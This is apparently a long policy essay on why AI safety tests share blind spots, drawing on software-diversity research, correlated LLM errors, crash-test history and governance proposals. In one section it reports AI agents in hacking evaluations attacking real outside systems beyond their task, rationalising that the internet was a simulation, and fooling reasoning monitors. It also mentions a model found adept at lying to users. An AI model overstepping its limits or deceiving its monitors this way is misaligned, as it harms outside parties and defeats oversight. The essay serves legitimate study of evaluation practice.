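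In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero. These mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of math. Shared faults appeared at both universities. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well.

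Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch the faults unique to one program and miss those that several programs share. Something similar could happen with AI models. Developers fix the problems their tests reveal, so those left in a released model may be mostly the ones the usual tests miss.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions may add less reliability than independence would predict, not that they are useless. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

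### A second test of a different kind

All 27 students worked from one specification, in one programming language. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens when two teams have to work in different ways. In their model, each method has its own difficulties, so an input that defeats one method may be easy for the other. With methods *A* and *B*:

P(both miss) = E[θ*A* θ*B*] = E[θ*A*] E[θ*B*] + Cov(θ*A*, θ*B*)

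The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same hazards, and negative if one tends to catch the hazards that the other misses. When it is negative, the pair is less likely to miss a hazard than two independent tests would be.

Type A is the test from the earlier example that misses 5% of the first group of hazards and 95% of the second. Type B misses 20% of the first group but only 5% of the second. Type B is worse overall, since it misses 18.5% of all hazards and type A misses 14%.

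| Pair of tests | Both miss | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two of type A | 9.25% | 1.96% |
| Two of type B | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| One of each | 1.4% | 2.6% |

The best pair includes type B, even though type B finds fewer hazards than type A when each is used alone. Two type B tests also do better than two type A tests, because type B finds each hazard at least half the time. An institute that ranked tests by how many hazards each finds alone would pick type A twice and end up with the worst pair in the table.

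A mixed pair is also a fairly safe choice when nobody knows the miss rates. Since (θ*A* − θ*B*)² can't be negative, θ*A*θ*B* is never more than the average of θ*A*² and θ*B*². A mixed pair therefore never misses more than the average of the two matched pairs, which is 6.4% in this example, though it could still miss more than the better matched pair.

It is hard to know which differences between tests matter. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a model of correlated failures that minor differences in how programmers work probably wouldn't prevent many of these failures. Similarly, rewording an AI test's questions or changing its harness may not be enough to give it different weaknesses. A test in which people watch an agent do a long job seems more likely to differ in its weaknesses from a set of automatically graded questions, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

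All of these models were originally about programs that fail, which isn't quite the same as tests that miss hazards, but the mathematics still applies. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, uses it to study different ways of finding faults in a single program, which is close to what AI testers do.

Institutes could measure the covariance by planting hazards in a model, extending the experiment with hidden abilities suggested earlier. Suppose they plant 40 hazards and each of two tests misses ten. If the misses are independent, both tests should miss about two or three of the same hazards. If they miss eight of the same hazards, the second test mostly repeats the first, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of test.

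### AI models often make the same mistakes

Testers now give much of their work to language models, which write test scenarios, simulate users and grade the results. If these models have similar weaknesses, tests by different institutes may too.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied this on a larger scale, with 349 models in one set of benchmark results and 71 in another. It measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

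When both models in a pair were wrong, some pairs almost always chose the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time, which isn't surprising, because one was apparently based on the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. An institute that chose one judge from each company might reasonably, but wrongly, have expected their judgments to be independent.

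More accurate models also made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported the same trend. When a good model makes a mistake, asking another good model is therefore less likely to reveal it. Better models don't necessarily fail together more often in total, because they make fewer mistakes.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which is worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

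Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared error. Answer-key errors can be common in difficult tests, as Humanity's Last Exam showed.

The failure of voting is still a useful warning for governments that compare several institutes' results. In the invented example, if a government acted only when at least two of three type A tests raised an alarm, it would miss 10.6% of hazards. Adding more tests of the same type would never bring this below 10%, because most of them would miss each hard hazard. If the government acted on any single alarm, it would miss 8.6% with three tests, and this figure would fall slowly as it added more.

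It makes sense to act on a single finding of a dangerous ability, because one success is enough to show that the model has it. Bad behaviour is harder to confirm, and every extra test can raise a false alarm, so a single finding of bad behaviour is a good reason to investigate but may not be enough to delay a release.

### The same judge for different questions

If ten institutes write their own questions but use the same LLM judge, the judge's mistakes will affect all ten. In Singapore's joint exercise, for instance, the judge tended to accept harmful answers if they came with a warning, and new questions would not have corrected that.

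A second judge helps only as much as its errors differ from the first one's. If each judge wrongly passes 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the second judge repeats 60% of the first judge's errors, 6% will get past both. The judges will also agree most of the time, which may make the institute more confident than it should be.

The worst case is a judge that shares the weaknesses of the model it is grading. A model may help with an ambiguous chemistry request because it fails to detect the danger, and a similar model grading the answer may miss it too. Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Earlier research had shown that judges favour their own answers, so an obvious precaution was to use another company's model as the judge. That precaution may achieve little if the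 two companies' models have become very similar.

This is another reason to check judges against people, as the International Network advises, since people are likely to make different mistakes. A good check would cover which answers the judges got wrong as well as how many, because two judges with the same error rate may get different answers wrong, which makes them useful together, or nearly all the same ones.

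### Benchmarks inherit one another's flaws

Separate benchmarks can share mistakes even when they use different judges, because their makers often learn from the same earlier work. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found widespread problems with construct validity. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

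The review recommends that people who reuse a dataset acknowledge its limitations. Reuse reduces the number of separate tests, because two benchmarks that draw on the same questions are partly the same test. Common habits, such as testing refusals mainly with openly harmful requests, can have a similar effect even when the questions are new.

The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety tests, and didn't measure whether two benchmarks miss the same hazards. It is good evidence that the causes of correlated misses are common, but it provides little evidence about how many hazards go undetected as a result.

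An older study, *Safetywashing* (2024), looked more directly at what safety benchmarks have in common. Ren and colleagues combined many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general capability and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with general capability. The researchers warned that developers could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress in safety.

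If five safety benchmarks all mainly measure capability, good results on all five are little better evidence of safety than a good result on one. A new model that is more capable than its predecessors but also more willing to deceive people could score well on all of them.

A correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is bad, though. More capable models may really be better at following rules and avoiding accidents. Testers could check whether a test measures anything besides capability by comparing similarly capable models that they know behave differently, such as a normal model and a copy trained to misbehave. The study also predates most current agents, and nobody seems to have repeated it for the tests that developers now rely on before a release.

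### Agents that acted outside their tests

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted on real outside systems during hacking tests. The official accounts suggest that there were fewer than five separate failures.

Three of the organisations used the same supplier, Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that builds environments in which AI labs test their models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular left test machines connected to the internet, although the prompts told the models they had no access. OpenAI said that a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment had also let its models reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

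Meta confirmed that Irregular was also involved in its case. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Irregular called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". If so, the three disclosures count as one failure.

Irregular and Anthropic describe the failure differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single scenario, in which a fictional business had the same name as a real website. Anthropic reported three incidents in July and said each involved a different scenario. Perhaps several scenarios had the same open connection, and Irregular was describing only the one that affected several customers. The difference is important because an open connection could affect every test in the environment, not just the one with the badly chosen name.

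Labs have few alternatives to Irregular. It has about 35 employees and is one of the few companies that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. A shared supplier can at least warn all its customers when one of them finds a fault, and Meta learned of its case from Irregular. But customers then rely on the supplier to warn them, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that they need to be able to find out later whether a faulty set-up affected their tests.

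UK AISI's incident happened in its own environment, so the supplier can't be the explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's accounts allow a fairly close comparison.

| | Anthropic's incidents | UK AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Irregular's | UK AISI's own |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits in the prompt | None on where to search | None specifically on using the internet |
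| Developer's hacking safeguards | Off | Off |
| Monitoring | No effective live monitoring of the tests | General security monitoring, not designed for the test |
| Discovery | A review of old transcripts | Unusual data leaving the system |
| Affected runs | 6 of 141,006 in the first review, and 1 found later | 10 of 122 |

The immediate causes were almost opposite, since one organisation thought its test had no internet access and the other had chosen to allow it. But both had turned off safeguards to see what the models could do, and both relied on the models to stay within the exercise without telling them clearly what was off limits or monitoring them effectively in real time. UK AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and didn't revisit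 that decision quickly enough as models improved.

One would expect this from a common assumption. It was reasonable for older models, so different testers adopted it separately, and then a new generation of models made it wrong for all of them within a few months. Using a different supplier wouldn't have protected a tester that made the same assumption.

The incidents also resembled each other partly because both organisations were testing the same model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. It caused one of the incidents in Irregular's environment and took 17 of the 19 actions that UK AISI recorded. It went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 UK AISI runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

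They may also have resembled each other because of the tasks. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model had trouble reaching the target it was supposed to attack, then went elsewhere. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. These obstacles can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

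The disclosures came close together partly because one led people to look for others. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier, although Anthropic's earliest case dated from January. UK AISI's discovery on 28 July seems to have been separate, since its own security team noticed the data transfers. SC Media attributes the Hugging Face breakout to a previously unknown software flaw, which makes it a different technical failure from the one at Irregular.

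The accounts therefore point to at least three technical failures: Irregular's open connection, the flaw in OpenAI's internal environment, and UK AISI's decision to allow internet access without close monitoring. Counting Google's case as a fourth would require knowing whose environment it happened in and what the testers had assumed.

### Why earlier tests gave no warning

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September, it had instead concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way, too readily deciding that the real internet was a simulation. Its pre-release tests had not shown that the problem was this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

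Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 5% chance of seeing one. They would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) is therefore close to 1 for any small test of this kind, so several institutes could each run one and all miss the behaviour.

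Yet UK AISI saw such behaviour in 8% of its runs. Its conditions differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which ones made the behaviour more common. The contrast suggests that testers can find a rare behaviour with less effort by changing the conditions than by repeating a test thousands of times. Anthropic has since built a test around a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

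Changing the method also helped the searches for past incidents. Anthropic's first review used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, though any mistake Claude tends to make could have recurred throughout its review.

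Anthropic found a clear case of such a mistake when it checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it reported in July. The monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The hacking safeguards shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents.

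## Who would run common tests, and can they be kept current?

Anthropic and UK AISI both designed hacking tests around what older models would do, and neither anticipated what the newer Mythos 5 would do. Someone has to keep a common test up to date, or everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake. Supporters of common tests sometimes cite car safety, where a few organisations have run and revised shared crash tests for decades.

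### What crash tests did for cars

Euro NCAP, which several European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, published its first crash ratings in 1997. Car makers objected that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned four stars about five months later, and in 2001 Renault's Laguna became the first car to earn five.

Euro NCAP's star ratings seem to reflect real safety. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) found that the risk of death in Swedish crashes was 68% lower (plus or minus 32 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of any injury was only about 10% lower. In the US, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in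 a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Cars with good ratings may also be better in ways that no crash test measures, so what the tests measure may not explain the whole difference.

A fixed crash test would have stopped being useful long ago. Euro NCAP gave Fiat's Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same car. The rating fell because Euro NCAP had made its tests harder and added new ones, not because the Punto had become more dangerous. Euro NCAP labels each rating with its year and warns buyers not to compare stars from different years.

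Car makers also made some very narrow improvements. In 2012, IIHS began a crash test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only 3 of the first 11 cars did well. By 2016, 13 car makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating.

IIHS then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating, and Toyota's RAV4 would have been rated poor. Some makers had strengthened mainly the side that IIHS tested. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that would help more cars sooner, which was sensible because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 cars earned a good rating.

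Other changes to the tests exposed similar gaps, even though nearly all new cars did well on the older versions by then.

| What IIHS changed | Year of first results | Small SUVs rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Small-overlap crash on the passenger's side | 2016 | 1 of 7 |
| Side crash with 82% more energy | 2021 | 1 of 20 |
| Older frontal crash with a second dummy in the back seat | 2022 | 2 of 15 |

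The back-seat result is the most worrying for AI testers. IIHS began that frontal test in 1995 with a dummy only in the driver's seat, and took 27 years to start rating how well cars protected back-seat passengers in the same crash.

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in cars that detected a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Repeating the official test in another laboratory would have given the same low readings.

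Crash tests are a good precedent for common tests, but only if an organisation keeps changing the tests and other people test in different ways. Crash tests also had an advantage that AI tests lack, because car makers take years to redesign a car and a four-year-old test can still be demanding.

### Five months to build, solved at the first attempt

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of them, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

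Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI wrote that it "was solved the first time we used it," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

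Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration made the test easier than its designers intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, though no login details. The results therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but are weaker evidence of whether they could get in. If Sol started from the same position, the mistake can't explain why both Astra models succeeded every time and Sol never did.

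Success rates on Zero Energy still separate Sol from the Astra models, but they don't show which Astra model is better. Cost still distinguishes the two to some extent, since the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Testers who record time and cost can therefore still learn something from a test after the best models begin to solve it every time.

When models saturate a test of a dangerous ability, the test leaves a blind spot because it shows a minimum level of ability but not how far beyond it the models can go. UK AISI therefore called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". But the test had no human defenders and the models' hacking safeguards were off, so real attacks with the public versions would be harder.

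Old tests remain useful for weaker models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, a cyber test. Once a test is too easy for the best models, a government can still use it to see when anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability.

Building new tests fast enough is hard. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the length of the tasks that models can complete alone in one of its hacking suites has been doubling every few months. If the doubling time is four months, that length grows about 2.4-fold while testers spend five months building a test. To stay out of reach for a further year, the test would need tasks about 19 times as long as the longest that models could complete when work began, and even an excellent team could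 easily misjudge how to set that difficulty.

If a test takes five months to build and stays difficult for only three, the tester needs to be building about two at any time for each hazard.

### Rotation, new versions and hidden questions

Testers can keep a large bank of questions and use only some of them each time. This makes it harder to train for particular questions, but repeated tests expose more of the bank. Suppose a developer submits ten models, and each answers 100 questions chosen at random from a bank of 1,000. If the models run on the developer's own computers, the developer will have received about 65% of the bank by the end (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The tester then has to pay experts to write replacements or accept that those questions are no longer secret.

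Rotation also makes scores harder to compare, because one selection may be easier than another. Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions from one year to the next. AI testers can do the same, or run a few older models on both selections as a baseline. But developers withdraw older models, and every repeated question gives them another chance to prepare.

A tester that wants to change more than the questions can publish a numbered, dated version, much as Euro NCAP does with its ratings. UK AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with better isolation between parts of the network and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should show separately how well a model breaks in and what it does afterwards. But a success on the first version won't mean the same as a success on the second, so results can't be compared directly across versions. Developers may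 also quote whichever version makes them look better, and a law that names one version could keep it in force for years after it stops being useful. A law could avoid this by naming the organisation that maintains the test and requiring it to publish its reasons for each change.

Held-out tests, such as DualChem, protect questions for longer but prevent outsiders from checking them. IIHS's passenger-side crash test suggests a compromise. A tester could publish one set of hacking or biology tasks and keep a second set private, changing a detail that shouldn't affect a competent model's score, such as the language of the request or the layout of the network. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the developer had made a narrow fix for the published tasks. Building both sets costs nearly twice as much as building one, and the tester has to guess which changes will matter.

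None of this would have made Zero Energy last much longer. The test was new, the models had no internet access during it, and there is little sign that OpenAI had trained for it specifically. The Astra models apparently solved it because they were good at hacking. Rotation and secrecy help when developers prepare for a test, but testers need harder tests when models become more capable.

Scores can rise too suddenly to show testers when to start work on a replacement. On Zero Energy, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded on every one, so a plan to start when the best model solved, say, a fifth of the attempts would have given no warning. Testers may get an earlier warning by recording how far each model gets before it fails. They could also build the next test before the current one is in use, which costs more but doesn't depend on predicting when models will improve.

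### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Someone has to pay for common tests and decide when to change them. A standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do both. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two companies on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

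The body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It doesn't seem to have launched by early December, as none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch. Many details come from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that TNW had not verified them independently.

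The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report, says it would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group was still discussing whether the authority would test models itself, as CAISSI does now. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming the authority's chief executive.

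If the authority doesn't run the tests itself, its power to decide who qualifies as an auditor may matter more than its power to set the questions. It could exclude the people most likely to find something embarrassing without changing a test.

The companies take as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its decisions.

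The planned AI authority would start without those arrangements. Stan reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. A developer could presumably refuse to join, or leave when a test became inconvenient. The three founders don't include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. In July, when a version with government involvement still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would determine whether a body like FINRA worked for AI. The two most important choices are probably whether to make membership compulsory and whether to have an outside supervisor.

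### Would the labs write an exam they could pass?

Labs have an interest in tests that their own models can pass. Rivalry between the three founding companies might lead them to test for a hazard that one of them handles badly, because the other two would gain from it. But if all three companies' models behave badly in the same way, none of them has a commercial reason to test for that behaviour, which is a serious problem for finding shared blind spots.

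Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about cooperation between the large labs. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as writing that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere is a smaller competitor, so it also has an interest in the outcome.

Supporters can reply that the labs know most about how their models fail and that their own tests sometimes stop a release. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because internal testing had found it adept at lying to users, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This shows that a lab can act on a bad result, but not that it would publish a test it expected to fail or give a rival the power to stop its next model.

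The authority could reduce the conflict of interest by giving outsiders most of the seats on its board and letting any qualified researcher propose a test. It would have to publish its reasons for rejecting a proposed test, so that critics could at least see which hazards the labs had decided not to test for.

Smaller companies worry instead that expensive requirements would protect their larger competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". A requirement that costs $10 million per model would hardly affect Google but could stop a startup from releasing anything.

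How serious this is depends on what developers are required to do. Twelve median runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in tokens, which almost any company could afford. Building the test was the expensive part, so small developers would gain if the authority built tests and shared them. If the authority instead required every developer to hire approved auditors and write hundreds of pages of documentation, the costs would fall much more heavily on small developers. Exempting less capable models, as Hassabis proposes, would also help them.

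Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Most of this dispute is about slowing development, and common tests may not need an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies didn't need one to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts pointed out that American authorities had said companies could share information about cybersecurity. Fladgate also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, which suggests their lawyers think existing law allows some cooperation.

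Existing law restricts how companies can use a safety standard against a rival. In the 1970s, a small company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at a competitor was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted an American engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's salespeople showed the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law.

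A lab's employee on an AI testing committee could harm a startup in a similar way. The Hydrolevel decision gives the planned authority a strong reason to keep employees of competing labs out of decisions about particular models. Sharing tests is probably legal, but who interprets the results could be a bigger legal problem than who writes the questions.

### Tests run by governments

A government can run common tests without asking rivals to agree. CAISSI already does so for developers that have signed voluntary agreements, and it has started to issue advice based on recent failures. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies advise testers to allow connections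 only to approved addresses and to expect that agents will often find misconfigurations.

That advice addresses Anthropic and UK AISI's mistaken assumption that models would stay within an exercise without firm controls. It appeared less than three months after those testers discovered their incidents, much faster than IIHS found its passenger-side problem, but following it is voluntary.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) plan is also voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, but says it isn't trying to make anything compulsory. The plan covers how companies develop models as well as how they test finished ones, because some risks now appear during development.

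Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none was law on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. UK AISI built a test in less than a third of that time, and it was outdated almost immediately, so Congress would do better to give a regulator the power to change its tests than to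 write the tests into law.

California already has a law that leaves more to developers. They design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government has powers to check what they say. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that this approach tries to produce better evidence before lawmakers commit to detailed rules. An obsolete test is less likely to become law this way, but the choice of tests is left largely to developers.

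Australia announced a stricter plan on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't said when the rules would start or which models they would cover.

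### When Britain lost access to new American models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies.

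The request may explain why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI earlier that month. The company said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the American review came first or the companies hadn't always followed the policy.

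UK AISI could do little about losing access, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain got its access back after 17 days. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles with helping to secure it.

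Asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release the following month, so it had access for at least some time.

A parliamentary committee has called for a law to strengthen UK AISI. Such a law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it couldn't make the US government let an unreleased model leave the country. Earlier in 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Britain could ban the sale of a model until UK AISI had tested it, but British customers would then have to wait.

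After AI agents attacked real outside targets during its hacking tests, UK AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls and live monitoring among the institute's first changes. Stopping was the responsible choice, but if UK AISI had been the only organisation able to run a common hacking test, nobody could have run it in those weeks.

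Relying on the American government as the only tester would be no safer. It might delay telling other countries about a dangerous ability while it protects its own systems, and its testers might miss something that British testers would catch. If other governments had given up their own tests, they would have no quick way to discover the problem themselves.

Governments can depend less on one another's decisions by sharing some tests as well as results. UK AISI could give CAISI a copy of its next hacking test, so that American staff could run it on a model that wasn't allowed to leave the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect, which should make this easier. British testers would still have to trust the Americans to run the test properly and tell them the result, so they would want to repeat at least part of it when they got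 the model.
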